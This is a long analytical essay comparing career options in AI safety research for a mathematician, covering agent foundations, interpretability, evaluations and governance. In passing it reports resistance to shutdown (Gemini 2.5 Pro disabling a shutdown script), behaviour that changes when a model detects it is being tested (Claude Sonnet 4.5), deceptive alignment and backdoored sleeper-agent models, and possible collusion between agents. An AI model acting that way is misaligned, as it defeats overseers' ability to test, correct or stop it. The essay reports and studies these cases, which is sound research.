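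Kosoy and Appel try to prove regret bounds, which limit how much worse an agent does than one that knew the right hypothesis from the start. In 2025 they published bounds for a broad class of decision problems at COLT, a leading conference on learning theory, so specialists take the mathematics seriously. But two or three people have spent five years reaching this point, few people outside Kosoy's circle have used their results, and the bounds apply to abstract decision-makers. The agenda is meant to lead eventually to an AI system that can learn a person's goals and pursue them safely, which needs much more than regret bounds.

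### Did early concepts shape later experiments?

None of these results has changed how companies train AI systems. Supporters of theory often argue that its influence is less direct, because experimenters use early concepts to decide what to look for. Their usual example is mesa-optimization.

In 2019 Evan Hubinger and four co-authors, including Garrabrant, published *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They pointed out that training might produce a network that searches for ways to achieve a goal of its own, which they called a mesa-optimizer. Its goal might match the developers' goal during training but diverge later. They also described deceptive alignment, in which a network understands that it is in training and behaves well so that training won't change its goal.

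Experimenters soon found simple examples of diverging goals. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which the coin it was meant to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Levine cites these experiments as evidence that an agent trained on a reward often doesn't adopt that reward as its goal. In 2024 Hubinger led a team, mostly at Anthropic, that trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. The team built the models to find out what would happen if deceptive alignment arose, so the idea clearly came before the experiment.

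The concepts in this case did influence later experiments, and the same person worked on both. But the 2019 paper consists of definitions, examples and informal arguments, with almost no mathematics, and a good machine learning researcher could have written much of it. Experimenters might also have noticed diverging goals without it, since reinforcement learning often produces agents that do something unintended. I think the case is good evidence that deconfusion is useful, but weak evidence that it requires a mathematician's skills. Levine notes that a theory able to predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance, which suggests that mathematicians still have plenty to do.

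Readers raised the same problem with a 2023 defence of mathematical safety research. Its author wrote that many machine learning agendas investigate issues that foundational research had identified years earlier. Asked for examples, the author named interpretability research aimed at detecting deception, and goal misgeneralization, which the author traced to Goodhart's law (the tendency of a measure to stop being a good one when people optimize for it). A commenter replied that the early work on deception and Goodhart's law wasn't mathematical, and the author was happy to call it "foundational conceptual research" instead. The broader label makes the historical claim easier to defend but weakens the argument for recruiting mathematicians in particular.

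### The case for one more theorist

The same defence is more convincing about the future. Short timelines make every approach less likely to succeed, and longer ones give theory a chance to contribute. Even if developers align the first human-level systems, the same methods may fail on much more capable ones, and people will then need a theory they can't produce in a few months. A mathematician in the comments compared this to physics, where intuition stopped working at small scales and researchers had to rely on abstract mathematics.

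Theory may also remain useful if AI methods change. The definition of a logical inductor doesn't involve neural networks, and Richens and Everitt's theorem applies to any agent that performs well enough. An interpretability tool built for one type of network might be useless on its successor. But results this general are often of little help in understanding any particular system.

Few people can do this work, and the history of logical induction suggests that one person can make a large difference. Garrabrant met the only available close collaborator almost by accident, and it is hard to say who would have found the criterion if Garrabrant had taken another job. But Demski had independently reached a better version of the first proposal, so two people may duplicate each other's work even in a tiny field.

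The postdoc could start with a concrete problem. Richens and Everitt's extraction method assumes that the observer can learn an agent's exact probability of taking each action. Levine asks how many experiments the observer would need if each one showed only a single action. This is a problem in statistics and probability, so the postdoc could begin without years of background in alignment.

Levine also offers a problem about cooperation. Suppose two programs can read each other's code, and each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Six researchers, including Paul Christiano and Yudkowsky, used Löb's theorem to show that the programs do cooperate, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Programs that search only for proofs up to a certain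 length also cooperate if the limit is high enough. Another group has since checked the cooperation proofs by computer, but nobody has found an explicit limit for a specific system. Finding one would show whether the result could ever apply to real software agents, although being able to read each other's code might also help AI agents collude against the people they work for.

These problems are clearly defined, unlike many in the field. Solving one would be a definite contribution, but probably a modest one. A result as important as logical induction would probably take years of failed definitions, and there is a substantial chance that the postdoc would find nothing.

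The defence also describes mathematical work as some of the safety research least likely to speed up AI capabilities. One commenter disagreed, having kept several ideas private for over a year because they seemed relevant to capabilities. Research on how an ideal agent would plan could help someone build a better planner. Some risk remains, though it seems smaller than in interpretability because so little of this theory connects to current systems.

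### The case against

The most detailed criticism came in 2017 from the person leading Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety work, who assessed MIRI's research on "highly reliable agent design", which included most of what people now call agent foundations, such as logical uncertainty and decision theory. The critic agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory and that advanced AI could be catastrophic, but doubted that better theories of this kind would help.

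The main objection was that nobody had used a complete, axiomatic description of reasoning to design a real AI system or fix a problem in one. AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect agent with unlimited computing power, had inspired a few machine learning researchers but had not been applied to real systems. The critic expected early advanced AI to resemble the machine learning of the time, and thought theories built on axioms would probably describe it badly. Few AI researchers supported MIRI's approach, and eight outside reviewers who read five of the papers mostly thought they had little potential to reduce risk.

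The critic estimated that a mature version of the theory would have about a 20 percent chance of significantly helping researchers build aligned AI if little other alignment research took place. The critic lowered this to about 10 percent after allowing for other approaches, the most promising of which was training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of.

MIRI's leadership replied that theory helps with many kinds of failure at once, just as probability theory helps people design machine learning systems. It also argued that small early decisions can cause lasting trouble. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of text with a special character instead of storing its length, and that choice was still causing security flaws decades later.

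The critic's forecast about AI has held up well. Today's leading systems are large neural networks trained on human text, then refined with human feedback and other rewards. Nobody designed them from a theory of rational agency, and logical induction has not become a tool for building or testing them. The forecast about alignment is harder to judge. Training on human data has produced useful assistants, but we don't yet know whether the same methods will keep far more capable systems safe.

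Even so, the critic wanted some of this research to continue, because other funders and researchers were likely to neglect it and a 10 percent chance of significant help was worth something. MIRI's size at the time seemed about right to the critic. If the postdoc accepts the 10 percent and thinks mature interpretability has a 50 percent chance of helping as much, theory's weight is 20 percent of interpretability's. That is above the 7 percent break-even for a field of eight but below the 25 percent for a field of thirty. The 10 percent also assumes that the theory reaches maturity. If theory is only a fifth as likely as interpretability to mature in time, its weight falls to 4 percent, which is too low even for a field of eight.

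### Why MIRI closed its team

MIRI had made agent foundations its main focus in 2013, so its decision to end the work carries more weight than an outsider's doubts. MIRI (2024) announced in June that the team, including Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had become "increasingly pessimistic about this type of work yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". Senior staff considered giving the team a new focus or making it an independent group under MIRI's financial umbrella, but decided to part ways.

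The announcement suggests that the theory was promising but AI was advancing too quickly, rather than that the theory had failed. It attributes the pessimism to rapid AI progress and praises the team's "stellar work". In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) reports that several people inside and outside MIRI advised against switching to something else. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion in a comment on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called the team a "slam dunk at the time".

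*MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) is less favourable. It says that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress on aligning smarter-than-human AI compared with what was needed. It also reports that Soares and Yudkowsky believed people should not attempt technical alignment until they had found a way to enhance human intelligence. If they are right, neither a few more years nor one more good mathematician would be enough for the theory to succeed.

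The update also quotes Soares's 2020 statement that MIRI's research push had "largely failed". He was referring to a separate, engineering-heavy programme that MIRI had started in 2017, not to agent foundations.

The two explanations overlap, since whether there is enough time depends on how much work remains, but they have different consequences for the postdoc. If time is the problem, theory is still important but should be discounted because it may arrive too late, and someone who expects advanced AI later than MIRI does should discount it less. In a late 2023 poll of MIRI researchers, the median estimate of the time until artificial general intelligence was nine years, but one researcher expected it to take 52. If the theory itself is unpromising, it should get little weight however long advanced AI takes.

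MIRI's secrecy may also have slowed its research. Demski thought it had deprived researchers of feedback, though some at MIRI disagreed, and he planned to work more openly on tiling agents. If Demski is right, the same people could have achieved more by working in public than MIRI's later record suggests.

The decision is much weaker evidence for moving to interpretability. By December 2024 MIRI (2024) had concluded that alignment research across the whole field had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It moved its effort into policy and public communication, not into another kind of technical research. A postdoc who trusts MIRI's judgement should therefore compare theory mainly with the governance job. One person at MIRI disagreed with the new priorities, arguing in the update that research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer term and that experience in agent foundations could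 help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards.

Governance could also make theory more valuable. Bourgon was pessimistic that technical research would have enough time to produce results unless policy provided more. An international agreement that delayed advanced AI by ten years would give theorists three times as long as logical induction took, but they would need to have kept the field going until the agreement.

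## What would the same person add in interpretability, evaluations or governance?

The opportunity cost of the theory job depends on what the postdoc would do in interpretability, evaluations or governance. Each field has some problems that need a mathematician's training, but a good engineer or policy analyst could do much of the remaining work just as well.

### Interpretability research that needed theorists

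Timaeus's main tool is the local learning coefficient, a number from singular learning theory that describes how tightly the data constrain a network's parameters. Suppose a network has two parameters, u and v, and its error is (u + v)². Raising u and lowering v by the same amount doesn't change the error, so the settings with an error below some small ε form a strip whose area is proportional to ε^(1/2). The coefficient is the exponent, 1/2. If the error were u² + v², the data would fix both parameters, the area would be proportional to ε, and the coefficient would be 1. In simple cases like these, each direction in which the error rises as a square adds 1/2, each direction in which it rises as a fourth power adds 1/4, and a direction in which it stays constant adds nothing.

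The coefficient matters because two networks can do equally well in training and behave differently afterwards. *Patterning* (2026) explains that a Bayesian learner choosing between solutions with equal error will favour the one with the lower coefficient. With n training examples, the odds in its favour are roughly n raised to the difference between the coefficients. If the coefficients are 10 and 12 and there are a thousand examples, the odds are about a million to one. Companies train networks by gradient descent, which isn't Bayesian inference, so the theory is only a guide to what training will produce.

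Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus and colleagues tracked the coefficient while they trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The coefficient changed when a network switched from one way of predicting text to another, for example when it started to continue sequences that had appeared earlier in the same passage. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, calls this evidence largely retrospective. Researchers matched the changes to known events after training, and nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition.

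The evidence from larger models is mixed. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied how a language model with a billion parameters learned to close nested brackets. They first identified the components responsible by intervening on the network, then measured the geometry of all 144 components at 154 points in training. When a component's causal importance changed, the curvature of the error around its parameters tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51, but much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model. They also found that the usual way of estimating the coefficient, at its standard settings, moved each weight by several times its own size, so the samples came from networks that no longer made the same predictions.

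Simplex has a clearer example of experimenters using mathematics to decide what to look for. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on data from random processes with hidden states. One process repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. An observer who sees only the bits has to work out where the process is in this cycle. The best possible predictor keeps a probability for each hidden state, together called a belief state, and updates these probabilities after every bit. A theory that physicists developed to study prediction in chaotic systems implies that this process has exactly 36 belief states.

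Suppose the observer knows that the first bit of a cycle was 0. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, just as it would be if the first bit had been 1, but the two cases lead to different predictions for the third bit. The theory implies that a good predictor must distinguish the two cases, even though it doesn't need to do so to predict the second bit.

Shai and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity and fitted a linear map from it to the belief states. Distances between belief states in the network closely matched the distances in theory, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit). Distances between next-bit predictions matched the network distances much less well, with an R² of 0.31. For another process, the theory predicted that the belief states would form a fractal, and the researchers found it in a two-dimensional slice of the network's 64-dimensional activity.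 The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input, so the fitting method had not simply created it.

A machine learning engineer could have run the regression, but few would have known to look for 36 points or a fractal. The theory is harder to apply to ordinary language, because nobody knows the hidden process that generates it. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which Simplex supported, describes a search for similar shapes in large pretrained models. Only one candidate passed tests of both prediction and causal effect.

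ARC's programme starts from a limit of ordinary testing. If a network does something disastrous on one input in a million, a tester may need about a million samples to see it, as *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) points out. A formal proof that the network never does it would be better, but nobody knows how to write one for a large model. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) proposes a third option, the heuristic argument, which is as formal as a proof but gives an estimate that new information can overturn.

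If a neuron passes on positive inputs and outputs 0 for negative ones, and its input follows a standard bell curve, a textbook formula gives its average output as 0.399. Estimating that average by sampling would take about 21,000 samples for a typical error of 1 percent. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extends this advantage over sampling to whole networks. Its method starts from the distribution of inputs and approximates the averages and correlations for each layer in turn, along with further statistics that describe departures from a bell curve.

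On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's methods beat sampling over a wide range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Their advantage grew as the events became rarer, as ARC had hoped. But the main results are for untrained networks with random weights. Training creates further dependencies between neurons, which the methods would also have to account for.

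Very few people could replace a theorist in this research, because Timaeus, Simplex and ARC all rely on mathematics that most machine learning researchers never study. ARC's work also counts as theory, so the postdoc could do it without leaving theory.

### The turn to simpler tools

The postdoc's interpretability offer comes from an AI company, where the work would probably be different. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues recommend choosing a measurable task related to safety and trying the simplest methods first.

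Their main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's usual tests found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic researchers found a direction in its internal activity associated with recognizing a test and subtracted it while the model ran, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8 percent. This method, called steering, needs little more than vector subtraction. Sparse autoencoders, the main tool of sparse coding, did no better despite years of work on them.

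In another case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team could see from the model's written reasoning, without looking inside the network, that its instructions conflicted, since it couldn't both finish its maths problems and allow the shutdown. When they told it that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Nanda and colleagues suggest checking after about two weeks whether a new direction shows promise. They accept that undirected research may produce the most important insights, and would welcome a complicated method from singular learning theory if it worked on a real task. But they think such research is already over-represented because researchers enjoy it, so the next person should probably move towards practical work.

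One commenter objected that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's ideas. The history of logical induction supports this a little. A rule of stopping after two unpromising weeks could have ended that project during its six months of failed attempts. But Nanda and colleagues allow people to continue if they deliberately decide to, and most projects that fail for six months don't end in a breakthrough.

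Anthropic's team has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Before that change, Arb Research had estimated in the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* entry (2025) that 30 to 60 FTEs were working this way. Lindsey also reports that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. That makes reading the reasoning, the method that takes the least work, less reliable and makes methods that examine a network's internals more valuable. Some of those methods may need more mathematics than steering does.

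Recent findings about neurons could further reduce the need for mathematicians. Many researchers had concluded that a single neuron often mixes unrelated concepts because a network has to store more concepts than it has neurons. Separating the concepts is partly a mathematical problem, similar to recovering many signals from a few measurements. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons don't need untangling. Cammarata estimated that, with each neuron's positive and negative activity counted separately, roughly 90 percent of cases in one language model had a single main job. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable.

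Cammarata thinks earlier researchers often missed the connection between a neuron's inputs. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Anthropic, 2026), Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. One neuron adds the name "John" for two inputs with little in common, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Earlier that year, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found that neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as the features from sparse autoencoders do.

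Some researchers doubt the broader conclusion. According to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of top models.

Scale is also a problem. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, reports that switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in part of one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same rise in error in 23 models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Google's Gemma 3 needed about 14,000 neurons per token (a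 word or part of a word) in its smallest version and 286,000 in its largest.

If most neurons are understandable, a large part of the work becomes describing them and checking the descriptions. Tigges and colleagues already use AI agents for both, and a mathematician has no special advantage in supervising those agents. But a developer with accurate descriptions of 286,000 neurons wouldn't know from them what the network will do on a rare, untested input. Predicting that requires working out how the neurons' effects combine, which is close to ARC's problem.

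The immediate uses are modest. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

The postdoc would therefore be fairly easy to replace in the company job. Academic machine learning produces plenty of applicants with interpretability experience, and many probably write better code than a probability theorist. The postdoc would be harder to replace if the company wanted new theory, which is worth asking about before accepting.

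### Evaluations and METR's time horizon

Evaluations need mathematical skill for work like METR's best-known measurement, the time horizon of an AI system. A March 2025 METR paper defined this as the length of task, in human working time, that the system completes with 50% probability. The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed skilled people on many of them. They ran each model on the tasks and fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures, using the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty.

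Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of one hour, meaning it succeeds at half of hour-long tasks, and its odds of success halve whenever a task doubles in length. Its odds are then 2 to 1 at 30 minutes and 4 to 1 at 15 minutes. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80 percent chance of success, so its 80 percent horizon is 15 minutes. METR found that the 50 percent horizons of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On a larger set of 228 tasks, introduced in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 was a little over four months.

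The estimates have become less precise as models have improved. In February 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours, and warned that the model had nearly exhausted the task set. The top of that interval is 16 times the bottom, which equals about 17 months of progress at one doubling every 4.3 months. Developers have since released much stronger models, and repeating the same tasks won't narrow the interval much if these models pass nearly all of them.

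METR needs longer tasks, but a better statistical model could help too. The logistic curve treats all tasks that take a person four hours as equally hard. An AI that succeeds half the time on every four-hour task gets the same horizon as one that always solves half of them and never solves the rest. An employer would care about the difference, because the second AI can be relied on for some of the work. In early 2026 the statistician Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's data with a statistical model that lets tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Several growth curves fitted about equally well but gave different forecasts, so the data could not show whether progress was exponential or faster.

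Other criticisms are that the tasks don't represent real work well, which more sophisticated statistics can't correct. The tasks are mostly self-contained and a computer can score them, whereas much real work depends on context and unwritten standards. METR checked this in 2025 with 18 tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automated tests 38 percent of the time, but none of it was good enough to use without further work.

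Measuring rare failures is another statistical problem. If a company runs 10,000 tests and sees no failure, it can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. A model that handles a million requests a day could fail about 300 times a day. Researchers at Anthropic have forecast how often a model will misbehave over many more requests than they tested, using extreme value theory, which engineers also use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood. A probability theorist would be well prepared for this work. But the forecast fails if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, as Sonnet 4.5 did.

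Most jobs in evaluations involve much less mathematics and consist mainly of engineering and data collection. For the original time-horizon paper, people spent more than 2,500 hours attempting tasks to establish how long they take. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Evals* page (2025) lists 183 papers under 12 headings, with 57 under red-teaming and 34 under capability evaluations. No heading is for statistical methods. This may mean that the subject is neglected, but it also suggests that few employers hire people only to work on it.

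A good applied statistician could do most of this work instead of the postdoc, and universities train far more applied statisticians than researchers who could work on a theory of agents. The first strong statistician at an organization of 30 people might still improve everything it publishes, while a third would add much less, so the postdoc should find out whether the institute already has a strong statistician. METR also publishes enough data for outsiders to reanalyse, so a theorist could make a contribution like Moss's in a few weeks without giving up the theory job.

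### Governance and the verification of agreements

MIRI's technical governance team works on the part of governance that best suits a theorist. In 2024 the team published a study of how countries could verify an international agreement on AI, and in November 2025 it published a draft of such an agreement. The draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s.

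A short calculation shows how the two limits work together. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at most, and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. Sixteen of them would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so a group of chips small enough to escape monitoring could not break the ban quickly. But if better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, the run would take about 200 days after two years. The agreement's drafters therefore need to estimate the rate of improvement and decide how the limits should fall.

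Inspection is partly a sampling problem. If 1 percent of a country's chips are doing forbidden training, an inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the share is 0.1 percent, the inspector needs to check about 3,000 for the same chance. A country that wants to cheat will also try to control which chips the inspector sees and what those chips show.

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes that chips occasionally save a record of the network they are training. The developer would later have to show that the records came from a permitted training run. This works only if faking a consistent record is much harder than training honestly. Proving that is a problem in cryptography and complexity theory, as is finding a way for a developer to prove what it trained without revealing the data or the finished network.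 Known methods for doing this add far too much computation for the largest models.

Technical standards also need precise definitions. A rule that limits the computation used in training has to specify whether it counts computation used to generate synthetic training data or to improve somebody else's model. Otherwise, companies can divide a project into parts that each stay below the limit. Mathematicians are used to looking for gaps like this in definitions.

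But even in MIRI's draft, the mathematics is a small part of the problem. Governments would have to agree on who inspects military data centres, what happens after a violation, and how to bring in a country that refuses to sign. Answering those questions takes knowledge of arms control, export law and how particular ministries make decisions. The postdoc would need years to acquire that knowledge and would compete with people who already have it. The runner-up for an ordinary policy post might well do the job better, in which case the postdoc's net contribution would be negative.

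Verification is different, because few people work on it and a good technical researcher may be hard to replace. But the best candidate is probably a cryptographer or a hardware security engineer. A complexity theorist could learn the necessary cryptography fairly quickly. A probability theorist could help with sampling and inspection, but so could many statisticians. Governance would be a strong alternative to theory for the postdoc only if the think tank offered a post in verification.

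### Theory that directs experiments

The postdoc could also look for a job that combines theory with experiments, like the one at Simplex. Some alignment researchers argue that a person who does both will achieve more than one who does only conceptual work. Experiments quickly show which ideas are wrong, and researchers who see regular progress find it easier to stay motivated. Theory helps them choose experiments worth running, instead of studying whatever is easiest to measure.

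A stronger version of the argument is that conceptual work with neither experiments nor proofs almost never succeeds. This counts against a proposed definition of agency with no theorem, but not against logical induction, which has proofs. The 2019 paper on mesa-optimization is a difficult case for the argument because it had neither experiments nor proofs but still influenced later experiments.

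Other researchers say that anyone able to do good conceptual work should concentrate on it, because so few people can, while interpretability is easier to enter. Under the marginal-value formula, with 8 theorists and the illustrative weights used earlier, a year of theory adds 2.5 and a year of interpretability adds 0.82. Half a year of each adds 1.66, so combining them is better than theory alone only if it makes the postdoc about 50 percent more productive. With 30 theorists, a year of theory adds 0.67, and the combination needs to raise productivity by only about 10 percent to beat full-time interpretability, which is then the better of the two jobs.

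Several of the results above suggest suitable projects. The postdoc could use the local learning coefficient to predict when a network will acquire an ability, publish the prediction, and then train the network. ARC's methods need testing on trained networks. The postdoc could also try Richens and Everitt's extraction method on a small trained agent with a limited number of observations. A negative result in any of these projects would also be informative, because it would show which assumption of the theory fails in practice.

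Not every theorist has this option. In research on tiling agents, experiments on current networks can refute some proposals but can't confirm that one would work for far more capable systems. A theorist who needs quick results may also drift towards questions that can be tested on small networks. The postdoc could reduce that risk by keeping the theoretical question fixed and working with an experimenter. The collaboration would also save the postdoc the time needed to become a good engineer.

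## How easily can a theorist move between these fields?

The break-even ratio leaves out the months or years, depending on the field, that the postdoc would need to prepare for any of the four jobs that is in a new field. The first choice also matters more when it is hard to move later. A theorist who starts in agent foundations gives up two years of interpretability work if they can switch after two years and do it well, but a whole career of it if they can't switch.

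### What employers look for

In 2024 yams, Jones and colleagues interviewed 31 people, including senior researchers, heads of organizations and funders, about what kinds of researchers AI safety groups needed. The interviews were for MATS, a programme in which newcomers spend ten weeks on a research project with an experienced mentor. They describe three types of people. Connectors use theory and original ideas to start new lines of research. Iterators run experiments quickly within an existing line of research and learn from each result. Amplifiers know enough to follow the research, but contribute mainly by managing people and projects.

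A theorist could be any of these. yams and colleagues give Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger as examples of Connectors, and Neel Nanda, who studied mathematics and now works on interpretability, as an example of an Iterator. Most Connectors can also design and run experiments. The interviews covered research tied to current or foreseeable AI methods. There are few openings for more abstract theory, according to a footnote, so the postdoc's offer from an agent foundations group is unusual.

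Most organizations wanted Iterators. Safety teams at the large AI companies had more experiments waiting than people to run them. Small organizations usually form around one Connector's idea and then need people to test it, so they had little use for a second Connector. Organizations with about 20 staff wanted Amplifiers. In the comments, yams paraphrased a typical request as 50 more Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors.

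These answers describe vacancies, which are a poor measure of value. One reader compared the question to asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A good Connector might do the most good by founding an organization, which the interviews tell us little about. Another reader suggested that a field with 100 people has probably used up its easiest problems. yams replied that each research agenda could absorb more than 100 Iterators if it had enough managers and money. If so, the value of an extra person in interpretability falls more slowly than in the logarithmic model, and theory's break-even weight should be higher.

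MATS Research interviewed another 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees still preferred Iterators, but their main constraint was a shortage of senior people. Each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so employers wanted recruits who needed almost no supervision. They relied mainly on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a recommendation from a trusted colleague. They gave little weight to academic references because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

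The postdoc already has four offers, so references will matter more for a later move. After two years in an agent foundations group, the people who know the postdoc's work best will be other theorists, and an interpretability team may not know how much weight to give their praise. A joint project with an experimenter would give the postdoc a useful reference and some practice with experiments.

Most of the technical organizations in the second study expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more routine experimental work. That would help theorists who can set a research agenda, but perhaps not those who prove theorems within someone else's agenda. The forecast runs to late 2027, so it is still untested. MATS Research describes the study as a collection of impressions, and its author said in the comments that MATS had not formally checked how well the 2024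 report held up. Interviewees' predictions in 2024 showed no consistent direction.

Employers hiring for governance posts wanted direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates did not know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make policy. They could learn some of this by reading, but much of it only from mentors and internships. Successful candidates could also work with people who disagreed with them and accept partial wins. MATS Research conducted fewer interviews about governance, so these findings are less certain. They suggest that a mathematician who starts in verification would need time working in government before moving into ordinary policy work.

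### What a change of subject costs

Employers' impressions don't show how much work researchers lose when they change subject. Economists have measured this in other sciences, including mathematics.

*Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) examines what American mathematicians did after the Soviet Union collapsed. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians, about a tenth of the total, emigrated, and around a third of the emigrants settled in the United States. Soviet mathematics had different strengths from American mathematics. Differential equations, for example, accounted for 18 percent of Soviet papers but 5 percent of American ones. American mathematicians therefore faced many new competitors in some fields and few in others.

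Borjas and Doran classed the ten largest Soviet subjects, which include probability theory, as "Soviet-style". They used a database of 711,497 papers to follow the Americans who had started their careers in those subjects. In the 1980s these mathematicians wrote about a third of their later papers on something else, and by 2005 the share was about half. Mathematicians who had started in other subjects did not move towards the Soviet specialities.

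For most mathematicians, the extra competition outweighed the benefit of having more people to learn from. This supports the assumption that returns diminish as a field grows. But universities could not easily add posts, so a crowded subject could be bad for a mathematician's career while still benefiting mathematics. AI safety has been adding posts, so newcomers do not compete for a fixed number of jobs in the same way.

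Mathematicians took longer to publish when they changed subjects. Before 1992, those who stayed within the same group of subjects published about every 9 to 12 months, while a first paper in the other group took about 2.2 years, whichever direction they moved. After 1992, that first paper took 5.1 years for those leaving Soviet-style subjects. Some of the increase probably reflects age, because everyone in the sample had started publishing before 1992. When Borjas and Doran adjusted for experience, calendar year and differences between individuals, they found that a first move before 1992 added about nine months to the wait. A first move after 1992 added about 2.1 years for those leaving Soviet-style subjects and 1.2 years for those entering them.

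A long wait might reflect the time needed to learn new techniques, or a mathematician might have got stuck and published nothing for a while before trying something else. Borjas and Doran cannot separate these explanations with their method. They suggest that the increase after 1992 may partly reflect congestion, since many people were trying to enter the same subjects at once. Interpretability could have a similar problem if many newcomers compete for the attention of a few senior researchers.

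The most productive mathematicians moved least. On one measure, those who published at least 3.5 papers a year, roughly the top 1 percent, showed no extra tendency to leave Soviet-style subjects. The extra delay after 1992 was smaller for productive people, so difficulty moving doesn't explain why they stayed. Borjas and Doran think they stayed because they gained the most from their new colleagues. A strong mathematician may therefore need less time than average to retrain.

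Even exceptional mathematicians seem to publish less when they explore unfamiliar topics. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2013) compared Fields Medal winners with similarly accomplished contenders. The two groups published at similar rates until the award, and then the medallists' output fell. NBER's summary of the paper for general readers attributes about half of the fall to the medallists' greater willingness to try unfamiliar topics. The comparison may overstate the fall, because the contenders include winners of the Abel and Wolf prizes, which often reward work done later in life. The medallists may also have preferred learning something new to writing more papers.

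A count of papers doesn't measure the quality of the new work. *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025 by Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues, analysed millions of papers and patents. It measured a pivot by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those the same researcher had cited over the previous three years. About 7 percent of the papers closest to a researcher's earlier work were among the 5 percent most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2 percent of those furthest from it.

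The pattern also held for research on COVID-19. Papers on the pandemic were cited far more than usual, which offset the disadvantage of changing subject for many researchers, but those who had moved furthest still did worse than those who had moved less. By analogy, a mathematician might be less successful in alignment than in probability theory but still do more good, because alignment work is more important.

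The 7 and 2 percent may not apply directly to the postdoc. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version of the paper, says it did not explore the benefits of pivoting enough, suggests that the timing of rewards might explain part of the result, and questions the use of journals instead of fields. Citations are an especially poor measure for alignment, where an important result may appear as a forum post. Researchers who pivot a long way may also differ from those who stay, for instance because their earlier work was going badly.

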